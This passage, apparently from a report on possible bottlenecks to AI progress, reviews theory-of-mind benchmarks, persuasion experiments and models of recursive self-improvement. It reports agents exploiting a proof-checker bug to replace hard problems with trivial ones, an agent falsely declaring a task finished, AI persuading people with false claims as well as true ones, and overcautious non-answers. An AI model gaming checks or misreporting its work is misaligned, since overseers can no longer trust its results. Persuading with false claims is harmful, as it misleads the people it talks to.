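Tomer Ullman of Harvard replied within weeks by making small changes to the stories. In one of the originals, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and, without opening it, believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 passed the original versions but missed that the belief was different in the altered ones, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Ullman argued that failures like this should count for more than a high average score, since someone who understood minds would not make such mistakes.

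Kosinski's final version, published in 2024, used 40 new tasks written by an assistant who did not know what he hoped to find. Each task came in eight versions, six of them controls with true beliefs, and a model had to get all eight right. If each version has two possible answers, a guesser passes one task in 256. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. If errors are independent, that requires

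$$0.75^{1/8} \approx 0.965$$

or about 96.5% accuracy on each version, which a model that ignored the controls could not achieve. In a reply that *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) appears to quote, Kosinski also pointed out that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks and had tried them on an older model.

Neither side had tested whether people cope with Ullman's changes. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested this with 757 participants in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* and found that people also failed on half of them. GPT models did badly too, as Ullman had found, but his stories are evidently a poor test of the ability to understand other minds.

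The main part of the study compared models with people on five kinds of test. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them at recognising irony, taking hints and explaining odd behaviour in stories. It did worse than people only at recognising faux pas. In one story, Lisa visits Jill, who has just put up new curtains, and says the curtains are horrible. GPT-4 understood that Jill would be hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually answered that there wasn't enough information to tell. When Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time, so the problem was excessive caution rather than a failure to understand Lisa.

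Meta's Llama 2, the weakest model on most of the other tests, scored higher than people on the faux pas test. Its high score came from a flaw in the test. The correct answer to the question about the speaker's knowledge is always no, and Llama 2 seems to have generally tended to say that people don't know things.

### Mouldy crisps

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests separately whether a model knows what somebody believes and whether it can use that knowledge. Its 1,147 stories have two sentences each. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions, each with two options: whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

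| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4o's 15.3% shows that it consistently made the same mistake, judging Mary as if she knew what the reader knows. Reasoning step by step didn't reliably help. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned its way to the conclusion that her neighbour would keep away and call animal control, even though the neighbour doesn't know about the snake.

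Some of the errors on the last question may come from its wording, since "reasonable" can mean either wise given the facts or sensible given what Mary knew. But people were more consistent across the three questions, and the middle question isn't ambiguous in this way.

Models did much better when Gu and colleagues reminded them what Mary knows by including their own answers about this in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 96.9% on behaviour and 84.1% on judgement, and GPT-4o reached 82.8% and 42.2%. The models had the information they needed but mostly failed to use it. That is easier to fix than ignorance, but the problem did not automatically go away in newer models. GPT-5 did worse than o1-preview, which came out almost a year earlier.

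### Contamination and harder stories

Models may have seen published tests and their answers during training. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories, and GPT-4 did about as well on them, so it had not simply memorised the old ones. But the new stories followed the same logic, and a model that has learned the template can pass without tracking anybody's beliefs. In *ToMBench* (2024), GPT-4 scored 75.3% overall, against 86.1% for people, but it beat people on the false-belief stories. *ToMBench* attributes that result to how formulaic those stories are.

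One remedy is to have a program search for stories that models get wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored just above chance on ExploreToM, a test built this way. Training on similar stories raised accuracy by about 27 points, but a model trained this way may only have learned a longer list of templates.

Newer models do much better on the simple false-belief story, which is no longer a useful test for GPT-5. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models had to state how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 gave a probability of almost 100% to the container where the character believed the object was, even at low reasoning effort. GPT-4o gave it 43% in one condition and 77% in another.

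### Video, several people and live conversation

In real life, people often don't say what they believe. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) cites at least five recent tests that use video or several characters. In one of them, SoMi-ToM, models answer questions about the goals and actions of characters who work together to make things in a simulated world. When the test came out in 2025, models scored about 40 points below people when they saw events from a character's viewpoint, and about 26 points below after watching a full recording. Another test, EgoToM, used video from cameras that people wore. Models were nearly as good as people at inferring the wearer's goal, but worse at inferring beliefs and predicting what the wearer would do next. Some of these gaps probably come from the visual weaknesses described earlier, and the scores are more than a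 year old.

Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, had models act on what others know. Two to four AI agents share a simulated house, but each can enter only some rooms, knows some things the others don't, and can send only a few messages. The tasks differ in how many minds an agent has to keep in view. If $\phi$ is the fact that a bowl is on the table, then

$$K_a(K_b(\phi))$$

means that agent $a$ knows that agent $b$ knows it. After each attempt, the researchers also asked the agents directly what the others knew.

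In the headline result, none of seven leading models succeeded at any of the hard tasks in all three attempts, although they answered 45% of the direct questions correctly. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a model that succeeds on 7% of single attempts would succeed three times in a row on only about one in 3,000 tasks. On single attempts, success rates ranged from 3% to 8%, and accuracy on the direct questions ranged from 32% to 63%.

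The gap is still large, but it doesn't hold on the standard tasks, where the two Gemini models did better at acting than at reporting. They succeeded in about 40% of attempts but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly. A program generated the hard tasks by building on examples, most of which leading models had failed, and this selection may explain part of the pattern. Juneja and colleagues also give no score for people, who might find the message limits difficult too.

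Agents could complete every task in the benchmark when they shared all their information. The researchers examined 40 failures and found that 37 involved poor coordination. In one case, the only agent that knew which table to use addressed its first message to someone it couldn't reach, then sent its reachable partner an irrelevant fact. Human teams make similar mistakes, but an office assistant that made them regularly would be of little use.

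A model that gets better at theory-of-mind tests based on stories may not get better at conversation. Gong and colleagues took four techniques that raise theory-of-mind scores, applied them to GPT-4o and a small Llama model, and tested the models in conversation. None of the techniques significantly improved how the models handled mathematics, coding or document editing with simulated users. GPT-4o became slightly better at emotional support, but in a study with 100 real people the gains were often too small to notice. Both models are now old, and an assistant that can already solve a maths problem has little to gain from understanding the person who asked it.

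### AI against champion debaters

If models understood people as poorly as some of these tests imply, they should be bad at changing people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The researchers, mainly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, released the first version of the paper in June.

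In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told the participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Most groups of human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
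|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, partly spent practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

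No individual persuader did better than the AI's average. The coached debaters had studied their old conversations and seen what the AI would have written at each turn, but they improved by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

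The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It replied with 294 words in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was as persuasive as the coached debaters. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across the human and AI groups, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

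Producing a flood of claims requires no particular insight into the listener. But even the restricted AI was as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, so it must have chosen its claims reasonably well.

Five to ten months later, the shift produced by the AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by the human persuaders was no longer detectable. All the persuaders were strangers to their audience and could only type, so the experiments didn't test the advantages of a friend, or of a doctor in the same room as the patient.

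### Averages and individuals

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how much it helps to model a particular person's mind when persuading strangers. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat human debaters when it knew its opponent's age, politics and similar details, but had no clear advantage without them. A much larger study that year, by several of the researchers behind the AI Security Institute experiments, found that personalising the arguments added less than one percentage point to their persuasive effect.

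In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, and the correlation was at least as high for results that were unpublished when its training ended. But these effects are averages, and a model can predict an average without being able to predict each person's response. For example, a forecaster who knows that 70% of people prefer tea to coffee can predict the survey result exactly, but will be wrong about 30% of people if they guess tea for everyone.

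To test predictions about individuals, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. The model matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. With only basic facts such as age and race, it scored about 71%. So a model can use information about a particular person when given it. Its predictions are less accurate when the questions are further from the source material. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of people from their answers to hundreds of questions, and in 19 new studies the correlation between the twins' responses and the real people's was only about 0.2.

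In repeated games, a player meets the same opponent many times and can benefit from learning how that opponent behaves. Elif Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a repeated game in which both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. The fair solution is to take turns, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite even when its partner alternated. It could predict the alternation when asked, and it coordinated much better once the researchers had it predict its partner's move before choosing its own. *SimpleToM* found the same weakness, and a similar reminder helped there too.

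Newer models seem to be good at predicting what others will do. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers and predicted each other's moves on a scale that reached 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate how aggressive its rivals would be. The models were predicting other language models, which may be easier for them than predicting people.

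Meta's Cicero is better evidence of how AI handles human rivals. In 2022 it finished in the top tenth of players who played more than one game in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal. But it relied on a separate program to predict the other players' moves, so the result shows what engineers can build around a language model more than what the model learned from text.

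### Newcomers at work

There are far fewer tests of tone and gesture than tests that use written stories. In speech, "that's fine" can mean agreement or anger, and a transcript doesn't show which. Models do well on written tests of emotion. Six of them averaged 81% on five tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people in the original studies, according to *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* But choosing the best description of a feeling from a list is easier than noticing that feeling in a meeting.

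A workplace's unwritten rules are harder to test because nobody has listed them. TheAgentCompany, a 2024 benchmark, put agents in a simulated software firm with AI colleagues. One agent asked whom it should introduce itself to next, got a name, and declared the task finished without contacting that person. In spring 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. Staff talked Claude into giving out discount codes, and it offered employees 25% off even though they were nearly all of its customers. The shop lost money. A later version did better, but people could still exploit its tendency to be helpful.

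A shopkeeper learns within days which customers are trying to take advantage. Nobody has published a good test of whether a model can read a person this way over several months, keeping track of their moods, promises and changes of mind. Such a test would measure memory as much as social understanding, and a model could fail it for lack of either.

The evidence so far doesn't support calling social understanding a bottleneck for AI as a whole. Leading models can usually identify what somebody believes, and they predict strangers well and persuade them better than experts do. Their clearest weakness is failing to use the information they have about a person when it matters, and reminders or extra training have often reduced that. The question is more open for jobs built on long relationships, such as managing a team or looking after a difficult client. If an agent with reliable memory spent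 six months in an office and still misread its colleagues, and newer models did no better, social understanding would look like a limit.

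## Would one missing ability hold back everything else?

In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. The weakness soon stopped mattering for most work because developers connected the models to calculators and program code. A forecaster who had ruled out AI accounting and engineering because both need exact arithmetic would have overlooked this fix.

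A forecaster who argues that AI progress will stall because AI lacks ability X must assume that the goal requires X, that nothing else can do the same job, and that developers will be unable to supply X for years. The second assumption was false for arithmetic.

How much a missing ability matters depends on the goal. Strict definitions of AGI often require the ability outright. On the ten-ability score described earlier, a system without lasting memory cannot get full marks, but its other nine scores can still rise. The gap is therefore a reason not to call the system AGI, not a reason to expect a general stall. Automated AI research requires fewer abilities, mainly programming, running experiments and judging which experiments are worthwhile. Large economic effects require no particular ability, as long as AI can do enough valuable work without the missing one.

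### Amdahl's law

A missing ability can slow a whole job if the rest of the job has to wait for it. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the basic point about processors in 1967. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose AI makes 90% of a 100-hour job ten times faster. That part now takes 9 hours and the rest still takes 10, so the whole job takes 19 hours, about 5.3 times faster than before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 10 hours would limit the speedup to ten times.

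Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote so much code that human review became the bottleneck at the company. Anthropic then added an automated reviewer, which it estimated would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

The share $p$ can therefore grow too, which matters more in the long run. In the example, making AI's 90% of the job a hundred times faster instead of ten would raise the overall gain from 5.3 to 9.2. Extending AI to 99% of the job at its original speed would also give 9.2, but it would raise the limit on the overall gain from ten to a hundred. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes both effects in a model of AI research, where better technology makes AI researchers cheaper to run and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. In such a model, a permanently missing ability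 would matter if it stopped that share from shrinking.

### When one input can replace another

Amdahl's law assumes that the fast part of a job cannot take over the slow part. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. For two equally important inputs $a$ and $b$, a common formula for output is

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,a^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,b^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

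Suppose $a$ and $b$ both start at 1, and $b$ grows a hundredfold while $a$ stays the same. Output roughly doubles if $\sigma$ is 0.5, but grows about thirtyfold if $\sigma$ is 2.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well researchers and computing power can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They could do so fairly well in one version of the paper's model, but not in another that allowed for the growing size of the leading AI models. Four companies provide very little data, so it is still unclear whether millions of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

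People can also make up for some missing abilities more than others. People born blind use touch, hearing and language to replace much of what sight provides, but being good at chess doesn't help someone remember a client's name.

### DeepMind's list of frictions

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks, along with forces that might offset each one. They consider progress from AGI to superintelligence, meaning systems more capable than large organisations of people, so not every bottleneck is relevant to whether AI will stall before AGI. The last column below adds a judgement of each one's relevance.

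| Possible bottleneck | What might offset it | Does it apply before AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little good training data | Synthetic data, simulation, learning from interaction, methods that need less data | Yes, especially for skills that programs can't grade |
| Too little money, energy or hardware | Income from AI, greater efficiency, more construction | Yes, probably from around 2030 |
| Neural networks trained in today's way are not enough | Additions to the method or a new one, perhaps found with AI's help | Yes |
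| Research gets harder | More and better AI researchers | Yes |
| AI cannot form new basic concepts (the "abstraction barrier") | Large groups of AI agents, learning from interaction | Mostly later |
| Nobody can test general ability well or fast enough | Tests that AI creates, AI help for human graders | Partly |
| Governments or companies slow AI down on purpose | Economic and military competition | Yes, briefly in 2026 |

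The third row comes closest to the claim that today's systems lack something essential. Genewein and colleagues agree that enlarging text predictors alone would not produce AGI, but developers have already added reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning, and may be able to keep extending the method. They also name some weaknesses that might require a bigger change. One arises when a model learns to act from records of what people did. For example, a model might train on notes in which doctors prescribe a drug after seeing a scan. If it later writes such a prescription without a scan, it may treat its own prescription as evidence that the patient is ill. Genewein and colleagues say newer models have improved on all these weaknesses to some degree, but nobody knows whether the improvement will continue.

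The testing problem matters before AGI because training improves whatever the score measures. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and later staged a boycott. If agents can cheat in mathematics, where a computer can check every step, it will be much harder to build a reliable score for good management or teaching. Developers could have plenty of computing power and still be unable to improve those skills quickly.

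### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind group, suspects that a system trained on human words and symbols can only recombine concepts people have already formed. In his view, computation alone can't discover a new basic concept, because someone who experiences the world must first connect the physical reality to a symbol. Current models can use the concept of "force" because physicists worked it out over centuries and wrote it down.

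Genewein and colleagues illustrate the idea with a more extreme version of the pre-1907 test mentioned earlier. In their version, a model trains on as much text as today's models do, but with no science from Newton's time or later. They think the model would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

They are probably right about the model, but no single person in 1650 would have done it either. Physicists needed more than two centuries, new instruments and thousands of experiments. A fairer test would be whether the model could take one step, such as inventing calculus from the material Newton and Leibniz had.

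Some evidence also suggests that machines can form concepts people don't have. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues published a method for extracting concepts from it. They had taught these concepts to four grandmasters, and all four got better at solving positions that used them. Lerchner could answer that people supplied the rules of chess, so AlphaZero was exploring a world they had already defined. Genewein and colleagues make a similar distinction and count both AlphaGo's famous surprise move and AI's new mathematical proofs as discoveries within existing frameworks.

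Like the limit Zahavy describes, the barrier might not prevent AGI, since most jobs don't require new basic concepts. It could matter before AGI if, for example, continual learning requires a new idea that AI systems can't find. Human researchers would then have to find it, as they have found every such idea so far. Genewein and colleagues think that after AGI, large groups of agents could achieve more than any one agent, even if each stayed at human level.

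### Waiting for physical experiments

Even a system that can invent new concepts has to check them against the world. Genewein and colleagues call this constraint the embodied bottleneck. Chemical reactions take a certain amount of time, heavy objects move slowly, and no simulation can predict a new organism or the weather precisely for long. If AI progress depended on such checks, it could go only as fast as experimental science.

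By Amdahl's law, the steps that AI can't speed up limit how much faster the whole process can get. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, seven of them in clinical trials. If AI does everything else ten times faster, development still takes 7.3 years, which is only about 1.4 times faster. Anthropic accepts this kind of limit, and notes that no amount of intelligence can reveal what a drug does over decades of use without waiting decades.

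Some physical work is slow only because there is too little equipment. The 3,000 robot trials in the earlier example take one robot 75 hours, but a hundred robots could finish them in 45 minutes. More money can't shorten a ten-year study, but it can speed up most robot training. The embodied bottleneck is therefore a weaker argument for a long stall in robotics than for one in medicine or chip manufacturing.

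In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) argue that several of DeepMind's frictions are the same problem, a shortage of results that an independent source can verify. No amount of text generated by a model can prove that a shipment arrived, for example. Ding and Wang work for Alibaba and recommend commercial supply platforms as a source of such data, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their diagnosis still fits AI's uneven progress well, since progress has been fastest where results are easy to check.

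### Could AI solve research first and the rest later?

The main reply to the missing-ability argument is that AI research doesn't require a body, a sense of touch or a long relationship with a client. If AI becomes good enough at research, it could help developers add lasting memory, then better sight, then robotics. The third premise, that developers won't be able to add the missing ability for years, would then be false.

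Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect AI research to be among the first work that AI automates, because it is mostly digital and success is often easy to measure. AI companies also have detailed records of how they do this research and a strong reason to be the first to automate it. The group includes Hinton, Bengio and people from OpenAI and Anthropic.

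Anthropic has tested a small version of this. In April 2026 it had Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety: how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

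Research also needs computing power for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to work other than the final training runs of its products. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that a rapid software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. Computing power would be less of a limit if small experiments can predict what will work at full size, as scaling laws partly allow. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, and adding researchers can't easily shorten that.

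Research taste, the judgement of which problems and results matter, may be harder to train than programming. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked models to propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. But this selection favoured the models, and on 127 other occasions, when the researcher's choice was already strong, they did better only about 20% of the time.

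Anthropic replies that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart. This is a good reason to expect faster progress with current methods, but a weaker answer to LeCun and Sutskever, who think a new idea is what's missing. Automating that routine work would help test new ideas sooner, but someone would still have to think of them.

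The research-first route would probably work better for some abilities than others. Vision looks like the easiest case, because a program can generate millions of scenes and grade the answers. Researchers can test new memory methods on a computer too, but testing whether an assistant learns one office's habits over six months may take that long. Robotics needs data from real robots or from people at work, and a better algorithm could reduce that need but probably not eliminate it. Anthropic expects robotics to follow soon after automated research, but gives little evidence for how soon.

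### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how much AI would have to help with research for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and follow one point of improvement through a loop in which better AI increases research effort, more effort produces better algorithms, and those algorithms produce better AI. Progress keeps accelerating if one point leads to more than one further point.

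They estimate that a given percentage increase in research effort eventually improves algorithms by about the same percentage. Each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. The break-even condition is therefore

$$15 \times 0.065 \approx 1$$

In other words, each extra point of ability has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

They estimate the actual figure starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, when studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by then Anthropic staff had reported a fourfold gain, or about 9% per point. At that rate, each point leads to about 0.56 of another, which is too little to sustain the acceleration. In the simple model from the earlier section on stall predictions, feedback of this strength multiplies outside improvements by about 2.3, not far from the doubling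 METR reported at Anthropic.

The 9% figure is rough and probably too high. Staff gave the fourfold estimate for Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely an overestimate. More productive staff also don't increase the supply of chips. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff account for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain raises total effort only 1.6-fold ($4^{1/3}$), or about 3% per point. The loop would then be about five times too weak, which is at the low end of the range that Naam gives, drawing on the same model.

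But the effect of each point seems to be growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that, once AI did all the research, a 1% rise in research effort would improve AI by 1.2% to 1.9%, enough for progress to accelerate. If that lasted and nothing else got in the way, AI would be improving ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of about 1 for a closely related quantity, which is at the boundary between steady and accelerating progress. These numbers are poorly measured, and small differences in them lead to very different forecasts.

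Acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training depends on two processes and AI can improve only one of them. If their computing costs add up, total efficiency $A$ follows

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

As AI improves $A_2$, total efficiency approaches $A_1$ and then stops rising, as in Amdahl's law. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, and an observer might mistake a spurt for an explosion and the slowdown after it for a permanent stall.

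They also separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones the rest of the economy needs. AI could keep getting better at programming and mathematics while improving only slowly at messy work. A missing social or physical skill would not stop the narrow abilities from accelerating, but that acceleration might not supply the missing skill. It could do so if it led to an algorithm that learns from few examples and updates its weights during use, which would help with nearly everything.

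Revenue from better AI also pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their calculation because it works more slowly, but it could matter a great deal for robots. A company that earns billions from office software can afford to collect robot data for years before the robots make a profit.

### Working around a missing ability

Engineers can often get the result of a human ability without reproducing the ability itself. A dishwasher cleans plates without holding or scrubbing them, though it needs a special box and racks, and somebody to load it. Similarly, AI systems use programs for exact arithmetic and saved notes for facts they would otherwise forget. Groups of agents can divide a task that is too long for one context window.

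People can also make up for a model's lack of a body by doing the physical work themselves. In December 2025 OpenAI reported an experiment in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard method of getting new DNA into bacteria. Scientists at the company Red Queen Bio tested the changes and gave the results back to the model. The best version was 79 times as efficient as the original.

These arrangements work worst when a job requires many handovers. Ding and Wang give the example of an agent that buys supplies for a company in six steps, from finding sellers to confirming delivery. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole purchase succeeds about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). They recommend changing websites to suit agents, for instance by making the same search always give the same results.

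Their calculation allows only one attempt per step. If the agent notices each failure and can try once more with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole purchase succeeds 94% of the time. Workarounds are therefore fairly safe when the agent can see and undo its mistakes, but an agent that pays the wrong supplier may not get a second attempt.

A workaround also has to convey the information that matters. Notes preserve facts better than skills. Written instructions can help a human assistant mix chemicals, because there is time to read them, but not catch a patient who starts to fall.

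If an AI relies on people for physical tasks, those tasks take as long as before and limit how much the whole job can speed up, as Amdahl's law describes. This hardly matters in AI research, where physical tasks are a small part of the job. They make up most of the work in nursing or plumbing, and an AI adviser could improve that work without replacing many of the people who do it.
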